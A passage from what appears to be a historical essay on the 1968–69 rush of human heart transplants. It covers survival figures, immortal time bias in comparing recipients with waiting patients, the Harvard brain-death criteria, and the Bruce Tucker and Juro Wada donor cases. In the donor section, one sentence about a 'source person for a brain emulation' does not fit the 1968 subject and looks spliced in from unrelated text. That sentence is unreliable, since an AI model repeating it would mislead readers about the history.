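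No source shows that either man operated because the other did, though they competed in other ways. DeBakey had hoped to be the first to implant a complete artificial heart in a person, but Cooley did so in April 1969.

### What kept the follow-on attempts going?

After the first human heart transplant on 3 December 1967, a surgeon could still be the first in a country, a region or a hospital, and this clearly mattered. Teams in Łódź, Munich and Zurich made their countries' first attempts in early 1969, when the number of operations worldwide was already falling and surgeons elsewhere had seen many patients die. News reports from Bratislava treated the operation almost as an international sporting result.

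Still, the pursuit of firsts can explain only a minority of the operations. About 45 teams had done 134 transplants by June 1969. Even if every team's first transplant was partly an attempt to win prestige for its hospital or country, that accounts for only about a third of the total. The other 89 or so were repeats, and the five busiest teams did 53 of those. Cooley's fifteenth transplant, for example, did not earn him another first. These teams more likely kept operating because they expected to save patients and thought they were learning how.

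So many teams could join in because the surgery was easy. Time's *Surgery* explains that surgeons had once removed an animal's whole heart and then had to rejoin two arteries and six veins. Shumway's method, which everyone now used, reduced this to four seams. Åke Senning, who led the team in Zurich, told an interviewer that "you just have to sew". Barnard's account of his first case was in print before the end of December 1967, and a hospital that already did open-heart surgery needed little new equipment.

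Senning was right about the sewing, but some patients bled to death or received a heart that could not cope with high pressure in their lungs. Shumway complained of transplants at hospitals where he would hesitate to have a simple hole in the heart closed. Surgeons could learn the stitching from a journal article, but they needed experience to recognise rejection.

Surgeons had plenty of patients who might die without a transplant, which helps explain why they found it hard to stop. Once a team had told a family that it would try, waiting for better drugs meant letting that patient die. Cooley's answer to Nora is the clearest example. The supply of patients can't explain why the rush began when it did, because there were plenty before Barnard operated too.

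Donors were scarcer than recipients, as the three deaths in Bratislava show, so wider acceptance of brain-dead donors may account for some of the jump in the second half of 1968. *Time* reported that taking a beating heart from a brain-dead donor still seemed shocking to many surgeons two months before the New York meeting, where most of those present accepted it. Teams with patients waiting could then use donors they would previously have had to refuse. Monthly operations nearly quadrupled at about the same time, but new teams were also finishing their preparations, and nobody has separated the two effects.

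Press attention was enormous, and Fox and Swazey record that the mass media called 1968 the "Year of the Transplant". Even surgeons who did not want the attention got it. Shumway hoped the excitement over Barnard would distract reporters from his own first transplant. But according to Stanford Magazine's *A surgeon with heart*, a local reporter was at a wedding on campus when the hospital phoned to call back some nurses who were guests there. The reporter answered the phone, and the news got out.

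Some doctors suspected at the time that publicity was affecting their colleagues' judgement. In January 1968 The Harvard Crimson's *Specialists question transplant surgery* quoted one who found it hard to imagine a doctor acting on anything except a patient's need, but admitted that this was naive. The suspicion is reasonable, but hard to test, because a national first brought publicity and so the wish to be first and the wish for publicity usually came together. Newspapers also reported the deaths, sometimes within a day, and surgeons went on operating. Publicity was probably a stronger reason to start a transplant programme than to continue one, because each hospital's first patient was the most likely to make the news.

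The slow spread of results influenced the teams that started late more than the press did. A surgeon planning an operation in September 1968 could learn that seven patients from the first 24 cases were still alive in early July, but he could not yet know how the dozens of people who had received hearts over the summer would fare. In his foreword to the Montreal proceedings, the cardiologist Yves Morin wrote that teams had rarely planned a study in advance or stopped to reassess their results critically. He thought they had produced rather little solid knowledge for so many cases.

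Outside control of transplant teams was weak everywhere in the West. Early in 1968, the Board on Medicine of the US National Academy of Sciences advised that teams without enough experience or facilities should not be permitted to transplant hearts, as *Time* reported. But the board could not stop a hospital from ignoring its guidelines. In 1969, the Soviet forensic specialist M. I. Avdeev proposed a stronger control that no Western government had, a list of institutions and surgeons approved by the health ministry to transplant organs.

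Many hospitals reviewed their own cases. Before James Hardy transplanted a human heart in Mississippi in January 1969, his hospital's cardiologists and its committee on human experiments agreed that the patient was suitable. He could hardly move, he was likely to die within months, and a transplant might conceivably give him longer. Cleveland had a similar arrangement. These committees could stop a surgeon from operating on someone who was not ill enough, but they judged one patient at a time. None of them was responsible for asking whether another team should do its first transplant before anyone knew how the last thirty patients had fared.

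Morin defended this way of deciding. He argued that nobody could take away a doctor's right to choose a treatment based on the patient's condition and current medical knowledge, and he saw no sign that the surgeons had exceeded that right. Some surgeons used the same freedom to decline to operate. John Kirklin and Dwight McGoon, two of the most eminent heart surgeons in the United States, refused on principle to do any transplants.

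## What happened to the recipients, and did the operation lengthen their lives?

Of the first hundred people to receive a transplanted heart, 20 were alive in June 1969, all at least six months after their operations. Lower and colleagues, who gave this figure, wrote that most of the 20 had returned to productive lives. The other 80 had died, most of them within three months. Surgeons had offered the operation to people who seemed about to die anyway, so the deaths alone do not show that it failed. Whether it lengthened lives depends on how long the same people would have lived with their own hearts, which turned out to be hard to establish.

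### How long recipients lived

The most detailed worldwide figures came from the new transplant registry. Bergan and Kayhoe presented them at the Montreal symposium in June 1969, and they appear in its proceedings, *La transplantation cardiaque*. They cover every operation from January 1964, when James Hardy gave a dying man a chimpanzee's heart, to May 1969.

| Time since operation | Recipients still alive |
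|---|---|
| 1 day | 85% |
| 2 days | 75% |
| 1 week | 58% |
| 2 weeks | 53% |
| 4 weeks | 52% |
| 3 months | 31% |
| 6 months | 15% |
| 9 months | 7% |

The registry used an actuarial method, in which someone who had received a heart a month earlier counted towards the first month's figures but not the later ones. The last row is the least certain because few people had received their hearts early enough to be followed for nine months.

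The registry's six-month survival figure of 15% does not fit Lower's count. If 20 of the first hundred recipients were alive after at least six months, at least 20% of that group survived six months. Excluding the registry's three animal hearts, two second transplants and one heart-lung transplant would raise its figure only to about 16%. The registry was a few months old and may have been missing some reports. The true figure was probably between 15% and a little over 20%.

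A quarter of recipients died within two days of the operation, and more than 40% within a week. Hardly anyone died in the third and fourth weeks, but then the deaths resumed. A patient who survived three months had about an even chance of surviving the next three.

### Did experienced teams do better?

Several teams reported all their cases to the Montreal symposium:

| Team | Patients | Alive in June 1969 | Time since operation for those alive |
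|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town (Barnard) | 5 | 4 | 18 months, 9 months, 2 months, 6 weeks |
| Stanford (Shumway) | 14 | 6 | 9½, 8, 7, 3½ and 2 months, 2 weeks |
| Richmond (Lower) | 4 | 1 | about 10 months |
| Houston (Cooley) | 19 | 3 | over 6 months, nearly 3 months, 3 days |
| São Paulo (Zerbini) | 3 | 1 | 9 months |
| Montreal (Grondin) | 9 | 0 | |
| University of Michigan (Kahn) | 3 | 3 | about 9, 6 and 3 months |

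The totals make teams that had operated recently look more successful than they were. Two of Barnard's four survivors, for example, had received their hearts that April. A fairer comparison includes only patients whose operations took place at least six months before the meeting. Two of Barnard's three such patients lived for six months, compared with one of Lower's four and none of the nine in Montreal. At Stanford, three of nine did, according to the dates in a later list of the hospital's patients in *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data* (Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1973).

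These differences could easily be due to luck. If every patient had a one-in-five chance of living six months, whoever operated, a team with nine patients would lose all of them within that time about 13% of the time, as Montreal did, and would see three or more survive about 26% of the time, as Stanford did. A team with three patients would do as well as Barnard's about 10% of the time.

Doing more transplants did not seem to improve a surgeon's results much. Cooley had done more than anyone else, but only three of his 19 patients were alive. Morin noted in his foreword to the proceedings that the largest series did not necessarily have the longest survivors. Long laboratory experience did not guarantee success either. Lower had studied rejection in dogs for a decade, but three of his four patients died of it within three weeks.

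Stanford's advantage became clear only later. Clark, Schroeder and colleagues (1973), in *Cardiac transplantation in man*, followed the hospital's first 29 recipients, who received hearts between January 1968 and January 1971. They estimated that 49% lived for six months, 37% for a year and 30% for two years. Luck is unlikely to explain why the six-month figure is so far above the world's 15 to 20%. Part of the gap exists because the Stanford figures include later operations, and early survival there improved each year as the team got better at diagnosing and treating acute rejection. Experience did help, but it was mostly experience of looking after recipients, and most teams stopped doing transplants too soon to gain it.

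### Deaths in the first days

Acute rejection usually takes about a week to develop, so most deaths in the first two days had other causes. Some donor hearts were already damaged. The first patient in Montreal received a small heart that had repeatedly run short of oxygen while its donor was dying. The heart could not take over the circulation, even with several drugs. The surgeons had to keep returning the patient to the heart-lung machine, which caused bleeding in his lungs and kidneys, and he died after 42 hours.

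The Montreal team then began cooling the donor's whole body with a heart-lung machine before removing the heart, and rinsing the heart with cold saline. The next eight hearts all worked well from the start. One recipient needed a five-hour operation on a blocked aorta a day and a half after his transplant, and his new heart kept his blood pressure steady throughout. He died of a stroke on the eleventh day, when his body was severely rejecting the heart.

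High pressure in the arteries of the lungs also killed three of Stanford's first 29 recipients within 72 hours. Long-standing heart failure can raise this pressure, and a donor's right ventricle, which is used to pumping into healthy lungs, may be too weak to overcome it. Surgeons found it hard to identify such patients beforehand because, Lower explained, the resistance of the lungs is difficult to measure when the heart is pumping very little blood.

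Operating only on people who were close to death made such failures more likely. By the time Donald Ross found a heart for his second patient in London, the man was in a coma from kidney failure. The donor's heart had also been stopped for about two hours. The patient died after 48 hours without waking up. Clark and colleagues later concluded that the best candidate was fairly young and had only recently become severely ill. This created a dilemma, because the patients most likely to survive a transplant were also the ones who might live longest without one.

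### Acute rejection

Most recipients who survived the first few days had at least one attack of acute rejection. During an attack, white blood cells move into the heart muscle, which swells and bleeds, and some of its small blood vessels die. As the right side of the heart begins to fail, the patient feels tired and gains weight as fluid collects in the body.

Doctors treated attacks of rejection with very large doses of steroids, often with other drugs. At Stanford they treated 11 of the first 14 recipients for acute rejection, and reversed 19 attacks in nine of them. Lower and colleagues estimated that doctors around the world could control about 70% of attacks, close to what Lower's team had seen in dogs. Barnard said that even when treatment worked, his patients never quite returned to their condition before the attack.

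Closer matching between donor and recipient might have prevented some attacks of rejection, but the evidence was inconsistent. In Montreal, patients with better matches generally lived longer, and the one with the worst match survived only 11 days. Cooley saw a similar pattern in Houston. But Lower's first patient had died of rejection despite an excellent match.

The tests could miss an incompatibility, as they did with Lower's third patient. Before the operation, the laboratory mixed his serum with the donor's white blood cells and found no reaction. His immune system nevertheless began a severe attack on the new heart by the fourth day, and drugs could not stop it. The team later tested his stored serum against kidney cells from the same donor and found antibodies. His immune system had already been primed against something in the donor's tissues that the test on white cells did not detect.

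### Infection and the drugs

Barnard's patients received 500 milligrams of the steroid prednisolone on the day of the operation. The dose fell to 100 milligrams by the fifth day and to 30 milligrams after about a month, where it stayed for a year. They also took as much azathioprine as they could tolerate and were injected for months with antilymphocyte globulin, horse antibodies that many surgeons had hoped would improve the results.

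William Butler and other members of DeBakey's team found one reason the globulin was disappointing. They labelled some of it with radioactive iodine and measured how quickly it disappeared from patients' blood. In most patients it disappeared very fast because they had made antibodies against the horse protein, even though they were taking other drugs to weaken their immune systems.

The same group also tested the idea that heart patients had stronger immune systems than kidney patients. They injected people waiting for either organ with a shellfish protein that was new to their immune systems. All the heart patients made antibodies to it within two weeks, but none of the kidney patients did. This helps explain why immunosuppressant doses that protected a transplanted kidney often failed to protect a heart.

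Raising the doses left patients open to infections that a healthy person would easily resist. One of the Montreal recipients died after 106 days, and the institute's pathologist, Pierre Simard, found no rejection in the transplanted heart. But a common mould, *Aspergillus*, had invaded the heart, caused abscesses in his lungs, kidneys, liver and thyroid, and destroyed part of his brain.

The drugs did other damage. The longest-surviving recipient in Montreal lived 156 days, but steroids had weakened his bones so much that a vertebra collapsed. He died after inhaling his own vomit, and his surgeons thought the fracture had contributed. They judged heavy steroid treatment to be the leading cause of death, after rejection.

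Butler and his colleagues counted 26 deaths among heart recipients in Houston and attributed 13 to rejection and eight to infection. Butler described the two risks as linked, writing that patients lived "in a perilous balance between the two".

The official cause of death could also be uncertain. Some later accounts say that João Ferreira, the cattle drover in São Paulo, died of rejection, but his surgeons told the Montreal meeting that he had died of a blood clot in the lungs when the rejection seemed to be under control.

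### Coronary disease in the new heart

Recipients who survived the first few months often developed coronary disease in their new hearts. Five of Cooley's patients died of chronic rejection between four and nearly seven months after their operations. Coronary disease takes decades to develop in most people, but Ross's first patient in London already had fairly advanced narrowing of the coronary arteries when he died six weeks after his transplant.

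Lower and colleagues thought the process began when antibodies damaged the lining of the arteries. Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, stuck to the damaged areas, and the resulting clots turned into permanent tissue. This thickened the artery walls and narrowed the channel until parts of the heart muscle ran short of blood. Doctors had no easy way to detect this in a living patient, except perhaps by taking X-rays of the arteries. By the time the heart began to fail, steroids could do little.

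Some of these deaths came without much warning. Father Boulogne, a French priest who received his heart in Paris in May 1968, was in good condition about 17 months after the operation, then died when his heart suddenly stopped. Cooley gave a second transplant to one of the five patients whose first had failed from chronic rejection, but the man died less than three days later.

### The patients who lived longest

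Philip Blaiberg lived for 19 months after his transplant, but measurements showed his new heart pumping less blood than is normal. The cardiac index is the number of litres the heart pumps each minute for every square metre of the body's surface, and in a healthy adult at rest it is usually above 2.5. Blaiberg's was 1.94 before the transplant, 1.6 about five months after it and 2.0 in April 1969, 15 months after it. Both measurements of the new heart followed attacks of rejection, so it may have pumped better at first.

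Blaiberg nonetheless felt far better. He could live at home, write his autobiography and enjoy his hobbies. His doctors, Velva Schrire and Barnard, admitted that it was hard to judge how disabled he was, partly because the steroids kept him cheerful. He also spent 124 days in hospital in mid-1968 with rejection, meningitis and hepatitis. By the spring of 1969, his heart was failing again.

Barnard's third patient, Petrus Smith, had a much easier recovery. His donor had severe high blood pressure, which had made her heart unusually thick and strong. Smith left hospital after 38 days and later played in an exhibition tennis match against professionals. Nine months after the operation he had no clear signs of rejection, although he refused to let his doctors take any internal measurements.

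Dorothy Fischer, the fifth patient, lived longer than either of them, surviving for more than 12 years after her transplant. She was 37 and had had three operations on a heart valve when she received a new heart in April 1969. She did well at first, but by June she had had two attacks of rejection despite what was probably the heaviest preventive treatment anyone had yet given. She was also seriously ill from a reaction to the horse globulin. Botha, a member of the Cape Town team, told the Montreal symposium that he considered her match with the donor rather unsatisfactory.

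Nobody looking at the five Cape Town cases that June would have picked her as the one likely to live long. Butler and his colleagues said that no one had managed to predict which recipients would live longest. This made it difficult to defend the operation by promising to choose patients better.

### Comparing recipients with those who died waiting

Defenders of the operation pointed to patients who never received a heart. At Stanford, 11 accepted candidates died, after a month on average, before the hospital could find a donor. The Stanford team told the Montreal symposium that these deaths helped to justify continuing. In London, six people died while waiting for Ross to find them a heart.

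On these figures, the operation seems to have lengthened recipients' lives. The registry's percentages imply that recipients worldwide lived an average of about ten weeks of the first nine months after a transplant, counting those who died on the first day. That is more than twice as long as Stanford's candidates survived without a transplant.

The comparison is unfair because a patient had to stay alive long enough to get a heart. A patient who died two days after joining the waiting list almost always counted as one without a transplant, but one who could have lived for three months anyway had a good chance of getting a heart. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias because, by definition, no recipient died during the wait.

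A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Twenty patients join a waiting list on the same day. Two of them die every 10 days until day 100, and a transplant does not change when anyone dies. On day 45, with 12 patients still alive, six donor hearts arrive. Surgeons give a heart to one patient in each pair due to die on the same day.

The six recipients live an average of 75 days after joining the list. The other 14 live an average of 46 days, because they include all eight patients who die before any hearts are available. Recipients therefore appear to gain 29 days from an operation that did nothing. The false gain disappears if the comparison starts on day 45 and includes only patients alive then, because both groups live 30 more days on average.

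Counting survival from each recipient's operation does not always remove the error. If researchers compare recipients only with people who died on the waiting list, they select people who died early and leave out anyone who is still alive and waiting.

Candidates could also leave the Stanford list because they had improved. Brown and colleagues list one man whom the programme accepted in May 1969 and later removed. He never had a transplant and was still alive when they closed their records in March 1973, 1,400 days after his acceptance. The longest survivor among Stanford's 1968 recipients lived for 1,350 days with his new heart. An average that includes only candidates who died while waiting omits people like the man who improved, which makes the outlook without a transplant seem worse than it was.

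### What researchers concluded from the records

The first published comparisons suggested that the operation extended life, according to Brown and colleagues' summary of the early debate. Messmer and colleagues (1969) studied the patients at Baylor, the medical school in Houston where Cooley and DeBakey worked, and concluded that recipients had lived longer but that the extra time did not justify the suffering and other burdens. In 1971, Clark and colleagues also concluded from Stanford's records that recipients had lived longer, and Stanford continued its programme.

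In 1972 the statistician Mitchell Gail pointed out that both groups had compared recipients with candidates who died before a donor was found, so part of the apparent benefit came from the way they had divided the patients. The two studies therefore could not establish whether transplants worked.

Bruce Turnbull, Byron Brown and Marie Hu then reanalysed the Stanford records. By 1 March 1973 the programme had accepted 82 patients and given hearts to 52 of them. Some of the 52 received a heart on the day they were accepted, while others waited as long as 82 days. The researchers counted this waiting time as time lived without a transplant. They could then compare survival after the operation with survival before it among all candidates, including those who later received a heart.

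The apparent benefit largely disappeared. Survival after a transplant was consistent with candidates' survival while waiting. The researchers did not conclude that the operation had no effect, because few patients had waited long enough to show how candidates fared over many months without a new heart. They thought transplants were unlikely to have shortened life by much, and noted that some survivors lived far better than before.

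The same difficulty can be harder to spot. Hunt, Rider and colleagues (1976), in *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?*, reported that 52% of Stanford's 109 recipients up to August 1976 had lived for a year. Among the 69 who had survived for more than three months, the figure was 80%. The higher figure is useful to a patient who has already reached three months, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to have the operation, because it leaves out everyone who died in the first three months, when the risk was greatest.

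Crowley and Hu (1977), in *Covariance analysis of heart transplant survival data*, used a method that could account for several differences between patients at once. By then there were records for 103 accepted candidates, 69 of whom had received hearts. SAS's *Example 66.6 Model Using Time-Dependent Explanatory Variables*, a statistical software guide that uses the same records, explains that a patient's transplant status can change during the study, so a person who receives a heart counts first as a candidate and later as a recipient.

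In its simplest form, the model gives a patient's risk of dying on day t as:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx(t) + γz)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying risk on that day, and x(t) is 0 while the patient is waiting and 1 after the transplant. Another characteristic, such as age or how well the donor's tissue matched, is represented by z. A transplant lowers the risk if β is negative, raises it if β is positive, and makes no difference if β is zero.

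Whenever someone dies, the model compares that person only with others who were alive on the same day. In the invented example, deaths before day 45 don't affect the estimate, because nobody has had a transplant yet. After that, one recipient and one candidate die on each remaining date, from groups of equal size. The model therefore estimates β as exactly zero, which is correct.

When transplant status is the only factor in the model, the real records of the 103 patients show no clear effect on survival in either direction. This result is an average, and transplants could still have helped some patients and harmed others, so Crowley and Hu also looked at characteristics such as tissue match.

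Even this method cannot correct for bias in who got a heart, because Stanford's doctors chose recipients on medical grounds. If they favored the sickest patients, the operation would look worse than it was, and if they favored patients strong enough to survive surgery, it would look better. They could have avoided the problem by drawing lots among suitable candidates each time a donor appeared. But Stanford had only three people waiting in June 1969, so such a trial would have taken years.

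Results were probably worse at other hospitals. About half of Stanford's early recipients lived for six months, and even that was not clearly better than waiting. Teams whose patients had only a 15 or 20% chance of living that long are unlikely to have lengthened life on average, unless their patients had been much sicker before surgery. Individual outcomes varied widely, since patients who died in the first week may have lost several weeks of life, while a few, like Fischer, gained years.

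Barnard thought critics were judging the operation by the wrong standard. He told the Montreal symposium that only the patients were qualified to say whether it was worthwhile. When he asked Blaiberg when it had become worthwhile, Blaiberg said 30 minutes after the surgery, because he could breathe again without a struggle. This is good evidence that a transplant could bring immediate relief, but weaker evidence about whether other patients should accept one, because nobody could ask those who had died the same question.

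## What did the rush mean for donors and their families?

Recipients during the rush had agreed to take a risk, but the donors were unconscious, usually because of a head injury or a brain haemorrhage, and could not consent. A source person for a brain emulation could decide years in advance, but few people in 1968 had had any reason to think about donating their hearts. Surgeons therefore turned to relatives, who had only hours to decide and sometimes never got the chance. The way some teams obtained hearts hurt donors' families, and in Japan it probably helped delay the return of heart transplantation until 1999.

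### Too late or too early

A donor's heart could be damaged if surgeons waited for it to stop, but taking it while it was still beating could break the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, even removing a ventilator from a hopelessly unconscious patient risked breaking homicide laws.

Barnard waited for Darvall's heart to stop, though accounts conflict on how long he waited after that. *Heart Donation and Preservation* (Hess, Ziegler and Kaczorowski, 2022) puts it at five minutes after the electrocardiogram went flat. To limit the damage to the heart, the team then used the heart-lung machine to send oxygenated blood back through it while it was still in Darvall's body. Darvall only just met the older definition of death, because her heart had stopped when doctors switched off the ventilator, and it could still beat again, as it did in Washkansky.

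Hess and colleagues write that the early transplants that followed used a similar method. Some surgeons saw no point in waiting for the donor's heart to stop. According to The Conversation, Shumway called the heartbeat rule a "boy Scout definition" of death. Stanford Medicine says the pioneers there considered it common sense to use a brain-dead donor's beating heart.

Delay could damage a donor's heart even while it was still beating. Alexander Heggtveit, a pathologist in Ottawa, examined the hearts of 100 people who had died of head injuries or brain haemorrhages, leaving out anyone with a serious chest injury, shock or coronary disease. He reported in *La transplantation cardiaque* that half the hearts had visible bleeding under the inner lining. A quarter had worse damage, including scattered patches of dead muscle. He thought the most likely cause was a surge of stress hormones after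 the brain injury. Well-established damage was most common in people who had survived for a while after the injury, so a surgeon who waited to be certain that the brain had died might find the heart too damaged to transplant.

The doctors looking after possible donors felt the pressure. Raymond Hoffenberg was caring for Clive Haupt, whose heart went to Philip Blaiberg. Thirty years later he told the sociologist Margaret Lock that surgeons had been "hanging around" the intensive care unit and that he had sent them away, insisting that Haupt was not dead. Ino retells the interview in *Changes in newspaper coverage on transplants from brain dead donors*. In Boston, the cardiologist Alexander Nadas told The Harvard Crimson in January 1968 that one could imagine "vultures waiting for these people to die", though he had no evidence that anyone had mistreated a donor.

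### The Harvard criteria

Early in 1968, Henry Beecher of Harvard Medical School persuaded the dean to set up a committee on the definition of death. Its 13 members published their conclusions that August, in Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). They proposed that doctors could declare a patient dead whose heart was still beating if the patient:

1. did not respond to anything, including intense pain;
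2. made no movement during at least an hour of observation, and no attempt to breathe when doctors turned off the respirator for three minutes;
3. had no reflexes, with wide pupils that did not react to light;
4. had a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) lasting at least ten minutes, if the hospital had the equipment.

Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs such as barbiturates, because a cold or sedated brain can look dead and then recover.

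The committee wanted doctors to declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was legally still alive. It also wanted doctors who would later take part in a transplant to stay out of the decision, and it didn't want anyone to make the family decide. The World Medical Association adopted similar guidelines in Sydney at the same time, but its delegates could not agree on a precise definition of death, according to Time.

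Critics have long suspected that the committee redefined death in order to supply organs. The members gave this view some support. Their second stated reason for a new definition, after the burden that permanently comatose patients placed on families and hospitals, was that "obsolete criteria" could cause controversy over obtaining organs. One member, Joseph Murray, had performed the first successful kidney transplant. *A change of heart and a change of mind?* (1997), a study of the committee's files, provides stronger evidence. It concludes that transplant interests were particularly influential in shaping the final criteria, but "perhaps more kidney than heart".

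Still, doctors would have needed an answer even without transplants. Mechanical ventilation had spread in the 1950s, and in 1957 Pope Pius XII discussed when doctors could stop treating deeply unconscious patients. Rose-Innes's department in Cape Town had been withdrawing treatment from such patients before Barnard needed a heart. The 24-hour rule was also inconvenient for heart surgeons. John Alksne, a neurosurgeon in Richmond, told the Montreal symposium that the wait might be excessive, because many donors' circulation would collapse before it ended. He suggested X-raying the brain's arteries instead, since a brain that no blood could enter was certain to be dead. Transplantation probably made an existing problem urgent and influenced some details of the new criteria, but the rush of heart operations cannot have been the only reason for them.

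The committee had good grounds for saying that these patients would never wake up, but it did not show that a permanently unconscious person is dead. Philosophers and doctors still argue about this gap in its reasoning. In the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018), the bioethicist Robert Truog points out that intensive care can now keep some brain-dead bodies alive for years, but he defends brain death as a reasonable legal boundary between life and death.

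### Bruce Tucker

Ten weeks before the committee published its criteria, Lower did his first human heart transplant in Richmond, Virginia. The donor was Bruce Tucker, a 54-year-old Black man who had fractured his skull in a fall. An ambulance brought him to the Medical College of Virginia just after six in the evening on 24 May 1968, and neurosurgeons operated from eleven until about two in the morning to try to save him. Judge A. Christian Compton, who later heard the family's case, recorded that Lower learned of Tucker as a possible donor shortly after midnight, during the operation.

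By 11.30 the next morning Tucker needed a respirator, and a doctor soon noted that death was imminent. A neurologist made one recording of his brain, found no activity and considered him dead. At 3.30 in the afternoon a doctor switched off the respirator, and at 3.35 he pronounced Tucker dead. Lower had made the first cut in his own patient, Joseph Klett, at 3.33. Surgeons removed Tucker's heart at 4.32 and then his kidneys. His pulse and blood pressure had stayed mostly normal until about 4.30, so someone had presumably restarted the respirator.

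Nothing in the court's summary suggests that Tucker would have recovered. The neurologist thought Tucker's condition had very likely been irreversible when he arrived. But his doctors had tested him only once, and he may have been drunk. VCU's *The Case of Bruce Tucker and the First Heart Transplant in Virginia* quotes the medical examiner's note that, according to the hospital chart, Tucker had arrived intoxicated. A year later Alksne, who worked at the same hospital, warned the Montreal symposium that alcohol is a sedative. He said that if a patient's history was uncertain, doctors should test the blood and keep watching the patient for two or three days.

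The hospital also failed to find Tucker's family. The police went to the address on his chart and found nobody. His wallet contained a business card with his brother William's name, work address and telephone number, and William was at work within 15 blocks of the hospital for most of the day. A close friend asked for Tucker at three hospital information desks that afternoon without success.

The surgeons instead got permission from Abdullah Fatteh, the acting medical examiner, who treated the body as unclaimed. VCU notes that the law required a 24-hour search for relatives first. When William reached the hospital at about seven, staff told him that his brother was dead but did not mention the missing organs. The family learned about them from an undertaker. Klett, who was white, died on 1 June, and that day the *Afro-American* newspaper ran a headline about a "snatched" heart. According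 to The Conversation, Barnard's hospital had secretly decided against a Black recipient because it feared being accused of experimenting on an oppressed group.

William Tucker sued the surgeons and Fatteh for wrongful death, and the trial began in May 1972. The defendants asked Compton to throw out the case because Bruce Tucker's brain had already died. The Harvard committee had expected courts to accept such a medical judgement without a new statute, but Compton refused. He reasoned that if death meant brain death, a court might execute a murderer whose victim's heart was still beating, and the wife of a man on a respirator might be free to remarry. He thought the legislature should decide, as the Kansas legislature had in 1970. He also wanted the jury to consider whether the hospital had searched properly for relatives.

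After hearing more medical experts, Compton changed his mind and told the jurors that they could consider brain death too. The jury of seven white men found for the doctors. Converse (1975), in *But When Did He Die?*, concluded that they had in effect decided that a person dies when the brain dies. That is the most likely explanation, though jurors could also have blamed the fall for Tucker's death. Either way, the verdict did not vindicate how the hospital had treated his family. If Tucker was already dead, a wrongful death claim had to fail even if nobody had been entitled to take his heart.

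By then, Virginia had made it easier to take organs. From 1 July 1968, five weeks after the operation, a medical examiner could in some circumstances release organs without contacting relatives. The hospital publicly acknowledged the family's grievance only much later. A marker now commemorates Tucker, and VCU Health has named an auditorium after him. In VCU Health's *Uncommon compassion*, a family representative calls the marker a reminder of the importance of informed consent.

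### Publicity and the supply of kidneys

A Richmond newspaper identified Tucker as the donor three days after the operation. In his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque*, Yves Morin complained that newspapers elsewhere had published detailed accounts of donors' conditions, in several cases against the family's wishes. He blamed this publicity for a shortage of kidney donors, citing a participant in the symposium.

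Morin's explanation is plausible, because hospitals asked grieving families for kidneys as well as hearts, and relatives who had read about heart donors might have refused to give a kidney. But he gave no figures, and a shortage could have had other causes. If he was right, the rush harmed kidney patients, whose operation worked much better than a heart transplant.

To avoid further damage, Alksne advised doctors to tell relatives that the patient's brain was dead before introducing them to anyone who wanted organs, because a family still hoping for recovery could not discuss donation. He also thought it unjust to charge families for any care after that point, whether or not they agreed to donate.

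### Juro Wada and Japan

On 8 August 1968 in Sapporo, Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant. The donor was Yoshimasa Yamaguchi, a 21-year-old student who had nearly drowned. The recipient, 18-year-old Nobuo Miyazaki, lived for 83 days. Critics later questioned whether Yamaguchi had been dead and whether Miyazaki had needed a new heart.

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations investigated the case and summarised its findings in 1971. Muraoka (2019), in *和田心臓移植事件50年* ("Fifty years of the Wada heart transplant case"), compares them with Wada's report. Wada wrote that Yamaguchi had arrived with no measurable blood pressure and that more than three hours of resuscitation had failed. But the doctor who first treated Yamaguchi told the inquiry that his vital signs had been stable and almost normal, although he was not fully conscious.

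According to the inquiry, Wada's team kept anaesthetists and nurses away and gave Yamaguchi an anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant. The lawyers argued that a dying man would not have needed either drug. The surgeons also connected him to a heart-lung machine. Wada said this was part of the resuscitation, but the lawyers said it was preparation for removing the heart. Yamaguchi's mother later said she had been grateful to see the doctors working so hard for her son. She signed the consent form after checking that they would take his heart only once he had died.

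The evidence about Miyazaki was at least as damaging. Wada said that several of Miyazaki's heart valves were diseased and that only a transplant could help. Mitsuo Miyahara, the physician who had referred him for surgery, said that only one valve needed replacing and that Miyazaki might have lived for about ten years with an artificial one. Wada's team withheld the removed heart from the hospital's pathologists for about six months. When the pathologists received it, one of its valves came from someone with a different blood group. The inquiry concluded that somebody had swapped the valve.

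The lawyers held Wada responsible for both deaths but had no power to convict him. He maintained that he had acted properly. Six practitioners of Chinese herbal medicine had filed a murder complaint in December 1968, but The Press' *Transplant in Japan* (1970) reported that prosecutors decided not to indict him because they lacked evidence. Later accounts that say Wada was acquitted are misleading, since he never stood trial.

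Japan did not have another heart transplant until 1999. The Japan Times' *Obituary Juro Wada* (2011) attributes the gap largely to repeated criminal complaints against doctors who took organs from brain-dead donors, which effectively stopped the practice until a 1997 law permitted it. *A chronicle of organ transplant progress in Japan* (Brannigan, 1992) describes one such case. In 1984, surgeons at Tsukuba University transplanted a kidney and pancreas from a woman whose heart was still beating. Her husband had consented and said she wanted to donate, but a patients' rights group filed a murder complaint.

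The Wada case cannot explain the whole gap. Ino found that Japanese newspapers mostly mourned Miyazaki in 1968 and turned against Wada the following year. Hope faded further, as in other countries, when Blaiberg died in August 1969. Brannigan also points to religious and cultural beliefs about death and the treatment of the body. Even Muraoka, who thinks Wada unlawfully caused both deaths, doubts that the case had much influence on heart transplantation.

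That doubt seems too strong for the later part of the gap. Other countries were doing many more heart transplants by the 1980s, and the Japanese public was divided, with 47% supporting brain death and transplants in a 1990 poll by the broadcaster NHK. The memory of a scandal and the threat of a murder complaint could then easily deter a hospital from going first. Distrust lasted longer than the technical obstacles. Researchers at a Japanese company discovered FK-506, a powerful anti-rejection drug, in the early 1980s, but Japanese patients still had to go abroad for a new heart.

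## How did the operations stop when nobody had forbidden them?

Surgeons transplanted about thirteen hearts a month in the second half of 1968, but fewer than two a month by 1970. The Wada scandal helped deter surgeons in Japan, but most of the teams that gave up worked in countries where the operation was still legal. Several people had tried and failed to slow the surgeons down early in 1968, when there were only six cases to argue about.

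### Guidelines, a pause and a commission

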